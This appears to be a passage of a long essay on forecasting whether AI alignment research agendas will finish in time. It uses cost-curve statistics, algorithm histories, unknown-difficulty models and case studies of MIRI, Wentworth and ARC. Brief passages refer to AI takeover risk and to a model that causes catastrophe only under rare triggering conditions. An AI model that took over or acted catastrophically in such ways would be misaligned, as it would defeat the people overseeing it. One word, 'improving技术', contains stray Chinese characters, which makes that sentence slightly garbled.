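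The mathematics suggests that Wright's law can be estimated more precisely, and has its best chance of forecasting better than Moore's, when the growth rate of production has varied a great deal. If a research team has grown by the same percentage every year, a forecaster can barely distinguish the effect of effort from the effect of time. A team that shrank for a year and then expanded would be more informative, provided that somebody kept measuring its progress throughout.

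### How large the errors are

A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust an extrapolated trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for this and tested it on 53 technologies. They describe the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

In this equation, *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change in *y*), and *n* is a random shock. The typical size of the shocks is the technology's volatility, *K*. The drift is negative for a product that is getting cheaper.

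In a random walk, if a shortage pushes up the price of solar modules, the next year's fall starts from that higher price. A forecaster using a trend line would instead expect the price to return to the line. Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they reach. The same seems likely in research, where a team that loses a year to a failed idea does not usually make up the time.

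Each of their hindcasts had four steps:

1. Take six consecutive yearly costs, which give five yearly changes in *y*.
2. Average the changes to estimate the drift, and measure their spread to estimate the volatility.
3. Start from the latest cost and extend the drift into the future.
4. Compare the forecast with the actual cost, and divide the error by the volatility.

The division in the last step puts steady and erratic technologies on the same scale, so their errors can be pooled. Farmer and Lafond chose a very short history of five changes because most of their records were short and they wanted as many test forecasts as possible. They got 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

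The average change depends only on the first and last costs, because the costs between them cancel out. If an index goes from 1 to 4 in two years, the average change is the same whether the middle reading was 2 or 3.5. An unusually good final result therefore raises both the estimated rate of improvement and the starting point of the forecast.

Let *m* be the number of past changes and *t* the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error, measured in units of volatility squared, is

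(*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*² ÷ *m*)

The *t* in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The *t*² ÷ *m* comes from errors in estimating the drift, whose effect grows each year. The first factor makes the result larger because the forecaster must also estimate the volatility from the same few changes.

With five past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the result is 4 ÷ 2 × (5 + 25 ÷ 5) = 20. Its square root is about 4.5, so the typical error is about 4.5 times the yearly volatility. The table gives this multiple for other cases.

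| Past yearly changes | One year ahead | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Solar modules have a volatility of about 0.15. With five past changes, the typical error five years ahead is 4.5 × 0.15, or 0.67 on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of about two.

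The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, probably because shocks are not independent, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors with a version of the model that allows for this. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to be too optimistic, although few of the records were long enough to test them.

### An illustration with a yearly doubling

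Applying the formula to an alignment index that has been doubling every year is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the formula on such an index.

Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relationship:

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

A doubling is a change of 0.69 in the natural logarithm, so the line gives a volatility of about 0.55. Five years of doubling multiply the index by 32. Multiplying the volatility by 4.5, the multiple from the table, gives a typical error of about 2.4 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 11. The index might therefore grow about threefold or more than 350-fold.

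This combination is slightly inconsistent. The multiple of 4.5 includes the penalty for estimating volatility from five changes, but the volatility here comes from other technologies. Without the penalty, the multiple is 3.2 and the error factor falls to between five and six. Allowing for the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond observed raises the factor back to about nine.

The earlier index stands at 4 and would reach 100 in 4.6 years if it kept doubling every year. With an error factor of nine, the chance that it will have reached 100 after five years is only about 54%, and a result as low as 14 would not be surprising. After ten years, the chance is about 83%. These figures assume that the random walk continues and that no ceiling slows progress, which is optimistic for an index that stops at 100.

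An agenda with only three readings has just two yearly changes. When the forecaster estimates volatility from the record itself, the formula requires at least four changes, because with three the expected squared error is infinite. Two changes can still suggest a growth rate, but the margin of error around it has to come from another source.

### What is missing from the database

These error estimates describe technologies that turned out to improve. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies. They dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement and used the other 53 for the hindcasts. Most of the 13, including petrol and maize, had become slightly cheaper, but two, crude oil and nuclear electricity, had become more expensive. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled.

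Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, which made sense for a study of improving技术 but matters for anyone applying the results elsewhere. They tested significance on each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A product whose price fell for six years and then rose for ten could have failed the test and been excluded, along with the bad forecasts it would have produced. A funder judging a young agenda cannot apply this filter because the later years have not happened yet.

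Even the 66 technologies are a favourable selection. Nagy and his collaborators included whatever data they could find, so a product could enter the database only if somebody had made it, sold it for years and published its cost. Inventions that never worked are absent. Chemicals are heavily represented, mainly because the Boston Consulting Group published a book of their cost curves in 1972. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, which they think also explains the old rule that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production.

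The rates of improvement in the full list of 66 are still useful, as long as one treats them as an optimistic starting point:

- Five technologies got cheaper by 30% a year or more: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes.
- Another 48 improved significantly, but by no more than about 11% a year.
- The remaining 13 showed no significant improvement.

DNA sequencing was the only technology in the database whose cost more than halved each year on average. An alignment index that doubles every year is therefore improving about as fast as the most extreme case in the database, and the line relating speed of improvement to volatility is based on very little data at that speed.

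Nearly all of the improving technologies followed a roughly exponential path, but most improved too slowly to help anyone with a deadline a few years away. An index would take about 27 years to rise from 4 to 100 at the fastest rate in the slower group, and about nine years at the slowest rate in the faster group. A funder who checks only whether progress is exponential can therefore misjudge whether the agenda will finish in time.

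### Why an agenda is not a product

A cost record usually begins once the product works. The first solar cells already produced electricity, and engineers then spent decades making them cheaper. Researchers on many alignment agendas are still trying to find a first method that works, and the record of falling solar costs doesn't show how long that kind of invention takes.

The scales also differ, because a cost can keep halving for a very long time without reaching zero, whereas a detection rate cannot exceed 100%. The database therefore contains little evidence about how often progress levels off below a fixed target.

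The unit of measurement also has to stay the same. Farmer and Lafond admit that this is a problem even for products. Television sets improved greatly while their price fell, so the price record understates the progress. Some of the rising cost of nuclear power paid for greater safety. Alignment researchers change their units more often, for example when they move to larger models or stricter tests. Their closest equivalent to a unit cost is the effort needed to verify a line of software, for which there is no yearly record.

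Lafond and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found that technologies can improve significantly while production experience hardly accumulates. So a research agenda may progress even without a product. But the study's title, *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production*, shows that it concerns cases of fast progress. It is good evidence that such progress happens, but a funder can't use it to estimate how often, because that would require counting the laboratory technologies that failed to improve.

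Lafond and colleagues also cite a later study in which Magee and others measured experience by the number of patents each year. In some fields, costs fell exponentially even though this number did not grow exponentially. If that holds for research generally, an agenda might keep improving by a steady percentage each year without an ever-larger team. But patents are a crude measure of effort, and a field can also benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. An interpretability team of constant size, for example, may improve every year because computers get cheaper and AI systems write more of its code.

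### Algorithms

Algorithms, which are procedures for solving problems such as sorting a list, are a better match for a research agenda. Researchers improve on them by publishing better ideas, without anyone having to manufacture or sell anything first.

In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 important problems in computer science through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They compared the number of steps that successive algorithms need for an input of a given size and converted the gains into yearly rates. The spread was enormous. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, summarise the results:

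- About 14% of the problems saw dramatic improvement.
- Between 30% and 43%, a figure that includes the dramatic cases, improved at least as fast as computer hardware did under Moore's law.
- Around half improved very little.

*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a median improvement rate of 15% a year for inputs of a million items. A yearly average can hide a very uneven history. If nobody improves an algorithm for 39 years and somebody makes it 1,000 times faster in the 40th, the average improvement is 19% a year. A forecaster who took that average as a trend would have overestimated progress in each of the first 39 years and greatly underestimated it in the last.

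Li and colleagues found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in approximation, which means accepting a slightly wrong answer in exchange for speed. For 85% to 90% of the 118 problems they studied, approximation gave no noticeable speed-up, and very few of the gains were moderate. One large gain was in the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. The time taken by all known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of stops, and solving one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. A method that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

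Researchers often hope to make a hard agenda manageable by relaxing its goal, for instance by seeking a probable guarantee of safety instead of a certain one. The results for algorithms suggest that relaxing the goal usually makes no difference, though it can make a huge one. The comparison is loose, since guaranteeing safety is a different problem from planning a route through a list of stops, but it is a reason to check early whether the relaxed version is easier.

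A flat record can mean that no further improvement is possible, rather than that researchers are stuck. The maximum subarray problem, for example, is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The best algorithm for it dates from 1982 and is already optimal. Rome and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of the algorithms had reached the theoretical minimum growth in running time, while Li and colleagues put the share at around half. Memory use has even less room for improvement. Nearly 80% of problems have seen no reduction in memory use since their first algorithm, and most of those needed only a modest amount to begin with.

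Algorithm researchers can sometimes prove that an algorithm is optimal. It may still be too slow for the people who need it, but funders then know that spending more on the same method is pointless. Alignment researchers can rarely prove that a method has no room left to improve.

These histories also have a selection bias. Every problem on the list was important enough to appear in textbooks or a body of research and already had at least one working algorithm. Problems that nobody could solve are missing, and some alignment agendas may involve problems of that kind.

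### Adoption curves

Some databases record how many people or organisations use a technology instead of how well it performs. The newest results are the most encouraging in the whole literature on S-curves. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) collected 120 histories of adoption. He and his co-authors found that once they had adjusted for speed, timing and final size, nearly all followed the same shape. A single curve explained 93% of the variation. Its growth rate is

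*k* × (1 − (*Y* ÷ *L*)^(2/3))

where *Y* is the current level, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate at the start. Replacing 2/3 with 1 gives the logistic curve. The change makes growth slow down sooner. At 4% of the ceiling, a logistic curve has lost 4% of its initial growth rate, while this one has lost about 12%.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, report that forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. "Typically" refers to the median, so half of the errors were larger. Such accuracy is possible despite the finding that early data cannot reveal a ceiling, partly because the method doesn't rely on early data alone. It starts with growth rates and noise levels typical of other technologies and uses Bayes' rule to update them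 with the new technology's record.

More importantly, all 120 technologies succeeded, because Wagenvoort included only those that had reached at least 80% of their final level. The forecasts therefore predict how a technology will spread if it catches on. The 5% starting point, like Modis's rule about half-finished curves, depends on knowing where each curve ended.

The uncertainty is far wider for solar power, whose final level is unknown. Its growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential. Wagenvoort estimates that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. His 90% range for its output in 2050 is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, while the working-paper version of the study gives 18 to 290. An alignment agenda after three readings has a much shorter record than solar power, and forecasters have no collection of 120 finished agendas to draw on.

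Adoption and research also slow down for different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to follow the same curve. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) attributes the slowdown in adoption to a saturated market, in which everyone who wants the product has it. Research slows down when good ideas become harder to find. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that adoption no longer even looks logistic once the measure includes how intensively people use a technology.

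These databases are more relevant to what happens after the research succeeds. If an agenda counts as finished only once developers use its method, the forecast has to include time for adoption after publication. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) found in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that, across 31 technologies and 139 countries, the average delay before a country adopted a new technology fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. A handful of AI companies could move much faster than whole countries, so these figures don't show how long adoption of an alignment method would take.

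### A starting prior for a new agenda

The cost and algorithm records are the most useful guide to what a funder should expect of an agenda before seeing any results, because both include cases that hardly improved. In the table, "fast" means that a cost fell by at least 30% a year or that an algorithm improved at least as fast as Moore's law.

| Record | Fast | Slow | Little or no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
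| Unit costs, 66 technologies | 8% | 73% | 20% |
| Speed of algorithms, 113 problems | 30–43% | roughly 7–20% | about 50% |

The categories do not match exactly, and "slow" in the second row is the share left after subtracting the other two. Averaging the rows gives about 22% fast, 43% slow and 35% with little or no improvement. Both records leave out attempts that never produced anything that worked, so a new agenda's chance of failure should be higher than they suggest. A sensible prior is therefore about 15% for fast exponential growth, 40% for slow growth and 45% for none. The slow group includes agendas that level off before reaching their goal, because neither record shows how common those are.

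How much to correct for missing failures is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks alignment research resembles algorithm design more than manufacturing could reasonably put 25% on fast growth. The optimistic funder's starting figure of 80% would be hard to justify from any of these records.

This prior applies before the first readings come in. Suppose the index then reads 1, 2 and 4. The two doublings are evidence of fast growth, but weaker evidence if slow or stalled agendas often start the same way, perhaps because researchers try the easy cases first. If a fast agenda starts this way half the time, a slow one 10% of the time and a stalled one 5% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fast growth from 15% to about 55%.

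Now suppose the team tracked several measures and showed the funder the one that had risen most. Slow and stalled agendas would then produce an impressive start more often. If each did so 20% of the time, the same readings would raise the probability of fast growth only to about 31%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is a good reason to ask which measure the team chose before the work began and to see the results for all the others.

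## Agendas with no measurable trend

Some agendas, mostly theoretical ones, have no measure that rises before the work is finished. A mathematician may work on a theorem for years and have no proof until the end. A funder therefore has no trend to extrapolate, but still has to judge what the lack of a proof so far implies about whether the work will finish in time.

A year without results is weaker evidence about an agenda with no measurable trend than a flat year is about a measurable one. When the index in the earlier example stayed at 4, the probability of exponential growth fell from 30% to 7%, because exponential growth would have taken the index to 8. An attempt at a proof produces nothing in most years, whether it is sound or hopeless.

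How strongly a lack of early results counts against an agenda depends on how long success could take, and for most theoretical problems nobody knows that even roughly. Suppose a funder thinks an approach has a 50% chance of being workable and that, if it is, the proof is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. A workable approach then has a 70% chance of producing nothing in the first three years, while a hopeless one is certain to produce nothing. By Bayes' rule, three empty years lower the funder's estimate from 50% to only 41%, and eight lower it to 17%. If the range were 50 years instead of ten, eight empty years would lower the estimate only to 46%.

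### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to reason about one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. He assumes that each problem has a threshold *D*, the total effort needed to solve it, and that any smaller effort achieves nothing. A rough test for whether the model applies is that no tenfold range of effort should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

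Breaking such a problem into parts is of limited use for judging progress, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. Solving several of the others would then help only a little.

The simplest version of the model is log-uniform, which means that *D* is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. This holds from a lower limit *x*, where a solution first becomes plausible, to an upper limit *U*. Before any work begins, the chance that an effort of *z* will be enough is

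ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*U* ÷ *x*)

If researchers have spent *z* without success, *D* must lie between *z* and *U*. Multiplying the total effort by *k* covers the part of that range between *z* and *kz*, so it succeeds with probability

ln *k* ÷ ln(*U* ÷ *z*)

The lower limit has dropped out, so the funder needs to guess only *U*.

Suppose researchers have put 10,000 person-years (*z*) into a problem that could take up to 3.5 million (*U*). *U* ÷ *z* is 350, and its natural logarithm is 5.86. If they raise the total effort 2.5-fold, to 25,000 person-years, their chance of success is the natural logarithm of 2.5 divided by 5.86, or 16%. If they raise it fourfold, to 40,000, the chance is 24%. The first 15,000 extra person-years therefore add 16 percentage points, and the next 15,000 add eight.

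These figures assume that the problem has a solution. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the result by the probability that one exists. That probability should fall after a failure, but not by much. Suppose the funder began with 80% and a lower limit of 100 person-years. If a solution existed, 10,000 person-years had a 44% chance of finding it. Failure lowers the 80% to 69%, and the chance that a 2.5-fold increase in total effort will succeed becomes 11% instead of 16%.

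The log-uniform assumption can also be wrong. If every solution requires 1,000 person-years of routine testing, *D* can't be lower than that. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 person-years, much of the probability belongs near that figure. Researchers may also know that no solution is imminent. Nobody expects another $100 spent today to deliver fusion power today, although the formula gives it a small chance. The formula is more useful for judging the effect of a large increase in effort than for predicting whether a solution will arrive next month.

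### Laplace's rule of succession

An older rule gives much more hopeful answers. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats research as a series of independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. At the start, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), and at least one of the next *m* trials succeeds with probability

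*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

The table applies both rules to a problem that has already absorbed 10,000 person-years.

| Rule | Total effort raised 2.5-fold | Total effort raised fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, upper limit 100,000 person-years | 40% | 60% |
| Log-uniform, upper limit 3.5 million | 16% | 24% |
| Log-uniform, upper limit 350 million | 9% | 13% |
| Laplace, one person-year per trial | 60% | 75% |
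| Laplace, 5,000 person-years per trial | 50% | 67% |

Laplace's rule is so optimistic because, with one person-year per trial, it gives the first person-year a 50% chance of solving the problem, which is far too high for a hard theoretical question. Its answer also depends on the size of a trial, and research has no natural unit. The rule is better suited to repeated attempts of the same kind, such as test launches of one type of rocket.

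Cotton-Barratt discusses a third option, a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Under it, a problem that is still unsolved has probability 1 − *k*^(−*α*) of being solved by the time total effort has grown by a factor of *k*, and a smaller *α* means a harder problem. Laplace's rule with very small trials is the case where *α* is 1. In the example with an upper limit of 3.5 million, the log-uniform model gives the next person-year the same chance of success as an *α* of about 0.17. Cotton-Barratt thinks an upper limit is easier to guess than *α*, which is a good reason for a funder to prefer the log-uniform model.

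### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are the closest thing to a historical record of all-or-nothing research, because the dates when they were posed and proved are known. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, the four-colour theorem 124 and the Poincaré conjecture about a century. The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that notable ones have a half-life of roughly 100 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 7% chance of being resolved in the next decade, however long it has been open.

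AI Impacts warned that its sample was probably biased toward hard problems, because a conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous. The log-uniform model would still predict a roughly steady yearly rate if the total effort on a problem doubled at regular intervals, since each doubling covers an equal share of the range.

In 2026 this record stopped being a guide to how quickly mathematicians solve major problems. Of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, only one had been solved by the start of 2026. Two more were solved between September and November, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. If each problem had a half-life of 100 years, the chance of two or more of the remaining six being solved in a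 single year was below one in a thousand.

A forecast in units of effort may have stayed more accurate than one in calendar years, because AI can do a lot of work on a problem in a short time. But nobody has a good way to convert AI work into person-years.

Researchers in alignment theory often spend years looking for the right statement to prove, so faster proofs do not speed up the field equally. Today's AI should help far more with an agenda that lacks only a proof than with one that still lacks a conjecture.

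### MIRI stops after three years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that turned to alignment around 2003, was still looking for basic concepts when it began new research directions in 2017. It hoped to find a foundation for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

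A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, a hard subject or a flawed theory. Part of the reason for stopping was that he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed.

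Three years without a result would not justify this on their own. In the ten-year example above, three such years lowered the chance of success only from 50% to 41%. Soares and Yudkowsky had also seen from inside the project whether its ideas were making progress, though outsiders could not check that evidence. The deadline mattered too. If AGI had been a century away, the same record might have been a reason to continue.

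Outsiders also could not have judged the project from MIRI's publications. In 2020 its researchers and associates published new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when the true explanation may not be among those considered. Anyone counting papers would have seen a productive year. MIRI found this work interesting but warned that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole.

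Some of the staff left, some moved on to other ideas and some tried to rescue the old ones. The rescue attempts were reasonable, because Soares could not say what had gone wrong. Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of effort among several approaches. A failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the whole problem is hard, so the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. For MIRI, however, rescue attempts took time from the search for a better plan, which it had not yet found. Its leaders were just as pessimistic about most other proposals in the field.

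In January 2024 MIRI went further and put policy and communications ahead of research. It had concluded that the research was too slow to finish in time, so it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued some technical work, but had become more pessimistic that such work would succeed unless governments gave the field more time.

### Wentworth's yearly estimates

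John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has published an assessment of his own agenda almost every year. He studies natural abstractions, which are summaries of a system that any capable observer would use. The energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas in a box are enough to predict almost everything predictable about it, because collisions quickly erase all other information. Wentworth hopes that a general theory of such summaries will let people find human-relevant concepts inside an AI and make a suitable one the AI's goal.

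Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) gave his agenda a better than even chance of working in time, with AGI most likely 10 to 15 years away. He expected the field to agree on its main questions and tools within about five years. He also predicted that he would have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, which others could check much sooner.

The algorithms did not arrive, but in *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) Wentworth was slightly more optimistic. He revealed that he had originally estimated eight years, three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. His estimate was now seven, and he thought progress was on schedule or a little ahead. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice mildly slower. He acknowledged that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the gap was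 still too small to worry about.

An outsider could learn little from the drop in Wentworth's estimate from eight years to seven, since he was judging the pace by gut feeling and a year had passed. The missed algorithms were better evidence, but still only weak evidence against the theory, because he had also spent much of the year on conferences and training other researchers.

The next attempt to apply the theory was more discouraging. From late 2023, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change an image through the natural abstractions inside an image generator. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to consider the project a major mistake. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the wider field would soon settle on common questions and tools. He put the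 chance of a good outcome below 50%, and he and Lorell thought they needed to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track.

That multiplier is more useful to a forecaster than the earlier probabilities. If being on track meant finishing in the five years left of the original eight, the work would take 15 to 20 years at their existing pace. Wentworth thought AGI might be about ten years away, or only two or three if the newest reasoning models could soon improve themselves. He thought a threefold gain was possible because working with Lorell had already given him about that much.

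In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes one solid piece of theory, natural latents, which are mathematical conditions under which a summary of one part of a system contains everything about it that matters to the other parts. He does not know what the next piece will look like. One reader commented that the progress did not match Wentworth's claims about how close he was to success, and suspected that he was building a general theory from too few examples. Wentworth's basic strategy has hardly changed since 2021. He planned from the start to work on theory until AGI was 18 to 24 months away, then build the best system he could with whatever he understood by then. Under that plan, slow progress lowers the chance of success but is not by itself a reason to stop.

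### ARC finds a benchmark

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to look for alignment methods that would still work on very powerful AI systems. Its researchers want algorithms that can explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure, even if the explanation is far too long for a person to read.

ARC's early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the problem into three steps: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular action happened for the reason the explanation gives. ARC predicted significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It had no simple argument that the second was feasible and called it the main technical risk.

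For some time afterwards, ARC had no benchmark for judging its own methods. It adopted one in 2025, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the benchmark with an example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10^(−18), so testers would need about 10^18 random trials to estimate it. Someone who understood this structure could measure each condition separately, with about three million trials in all, and multiply the estimates.

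Finding such structure in general is very hard, so ARC set itself a more modest standard, the matching sampling principle. For any network design, there should be an algorithm that deduces a network's average output from a short explanation of its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The principle is not yet a precise conjecture, because ARC has not formally defined the difference between deducing an answer and sampling it. But researchers can look for such algorithms for one kind of network after another and see where they succeed.

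ARC has succeeded on several simple kinds of network, including those with random weights. According to the 2025 post, ARC was moving faster than at any time since the writer first interned there in 2022. But random networks have no learned structure to explain, so these successes largely avoid the step that ARC had named as its main risk. In 2026 one of ARC's researchers wrote that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it. The researcher considered success on simple examples a potential "huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". Nobody had turned the old third step into a well-defined conjecture, despite the prediction of progress within six months. If one part of the problem contains most of the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt warned it might, ARC could solve many more random networks and still be far from its goal.

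Insiders have drawn different conclusions from this record. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi explains why he became sceptical after a little more than a year as a researcher there. Most of the recent progress came after he wrote. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back to lead the organisation, although he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is feasible below 50%. He still considers the attempt worthwhile because he expects ARC's work to lower the risk of an AI takeover slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

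Christiano also expects that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. This makes the coming year more informative than an ordinary year of theoretical work. Suppose that probability is 40%, and that a workable agenda would never look like a failure. A year without signs of failure would then raise the chance of success from 10% to about 16%. An uneventful year slightly lowers the chance of success for most theoretical agendas, but here it would raise it, provided that ARC runs the tests that could show failure.

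### Science without a visible path

Richard Ngo, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to judging research by whether anyone can foresee its benefits. He was responding to Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind, which had given up complete reverse-engineering for more measurable goals. Ngo thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest ones will change the world. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to make that prediction before they had their theories, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

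Newton and Darwin succeeded without a visible path to their results, so an agenda shouldn't be dismissed merely because it has no measurable trend. But their success is a poor reason to expect such an agenda to succeed, because they are famous for the attempts that worked. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, which had no visible path either, and failed. Darwin could take more than twenty years over his theory because nothing terrible would happen if he was late.

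Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave the earlier reply that most progress comes from small steps. He added that anyone who thinks small steps could be enough should generally favour them. Ngo could accept that most progress comes from small steps and still deny that they will be enough for alignment. Wentworth argues that they won't be, just as nobody will reach the moon by gradually extending the range of gliders. He thinks researchers understand alignment too poorly to know whether a better score on one of today's tests brings them any closer to solving it.

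How much of the field's effort should go to theory depends on how likely the incremental methods are to fail. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods for alignment and control fail before broadly superhuman AI at 20% to 30%. He would devote the large majority of alignment work to building scientific understanding and only a little to fundamentally new methods like ARC's. If the existing methods do fail, he expects the field to have months or years, not decades, to find a replacement, so he wants some of that thinking done in advance.

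## How past forecasts of research progress missed

Wentworth's eight years and Christiano's 10% are judgements by people close to the work, and nobody can check them yet. Forecasters in other fields have made many similar judgements whose outcomes we know, and they missed badly in both directions. For decades they expected nuclear power to cost about a third of what it did and solar power to get cheaper far more slowly than it did. A funder who corrects an alignment forecast in the wrong direction makes it worse, so it would help to know what distinguishes forecasts that are too optimistic from those that are too pessimistic.

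### Solar power

Governments plan climate policy partly with integrated assessment models, which simulate the world's economy and energy use together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) compares 2,905 projections from such models with the actual cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall in cost averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. At 2.6% a year, the 2020 cost would have been 77% of the 2010 cost, and at 6% it would have been 54%, but it was actually about 20%.

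The modellers had built in limits, including a maximum rate at which solar power could spread and a "floor cost" below which its cost could never fall. Way and colleagues know of no good evidence for such floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. A floor cost is the same kind of assumption as the ceiling of a logistic curve, and these forecasters would have done better without one. Extending the long-run fall in the price of solar modules, about 10% a year, would have put the 2020 cost at 35% of its 2010 level, which is still too high but much closer to the actual figure than their forecasts were.

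Fear of ridicule may have made forecasters too cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

Forecasters have only partly adjusted. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, which contained more than 150 scenarios. The newer projections were closer to the historical trend, but most of the projected costs for 2050 were about what buyers were already paying. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected cost for 2050 was 30% higher than the current one. Wind specialists adjusted faster. Those surveyed in 2020 for *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) expected future costs to be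 half of what experts had predicted five years earlier.

### Expert judgement and extrapolation compared

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made at various dates up to ten years earlier, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range of likely costs. The others came from four statistical models that extrapolated past costs, either over time (Moore's law) or over the amount installed (Wright's law).

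A well-calibrated forecaster's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains the true value 90% of the time. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute, reports that the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the truth for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', which suggests that the experts were overconfident.

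Yet both methods gave median cost forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces probably changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests. The researchers also warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. Models need a record of past costs, so expert judgement is often the only method available for a new technology or a new alignment agenda.

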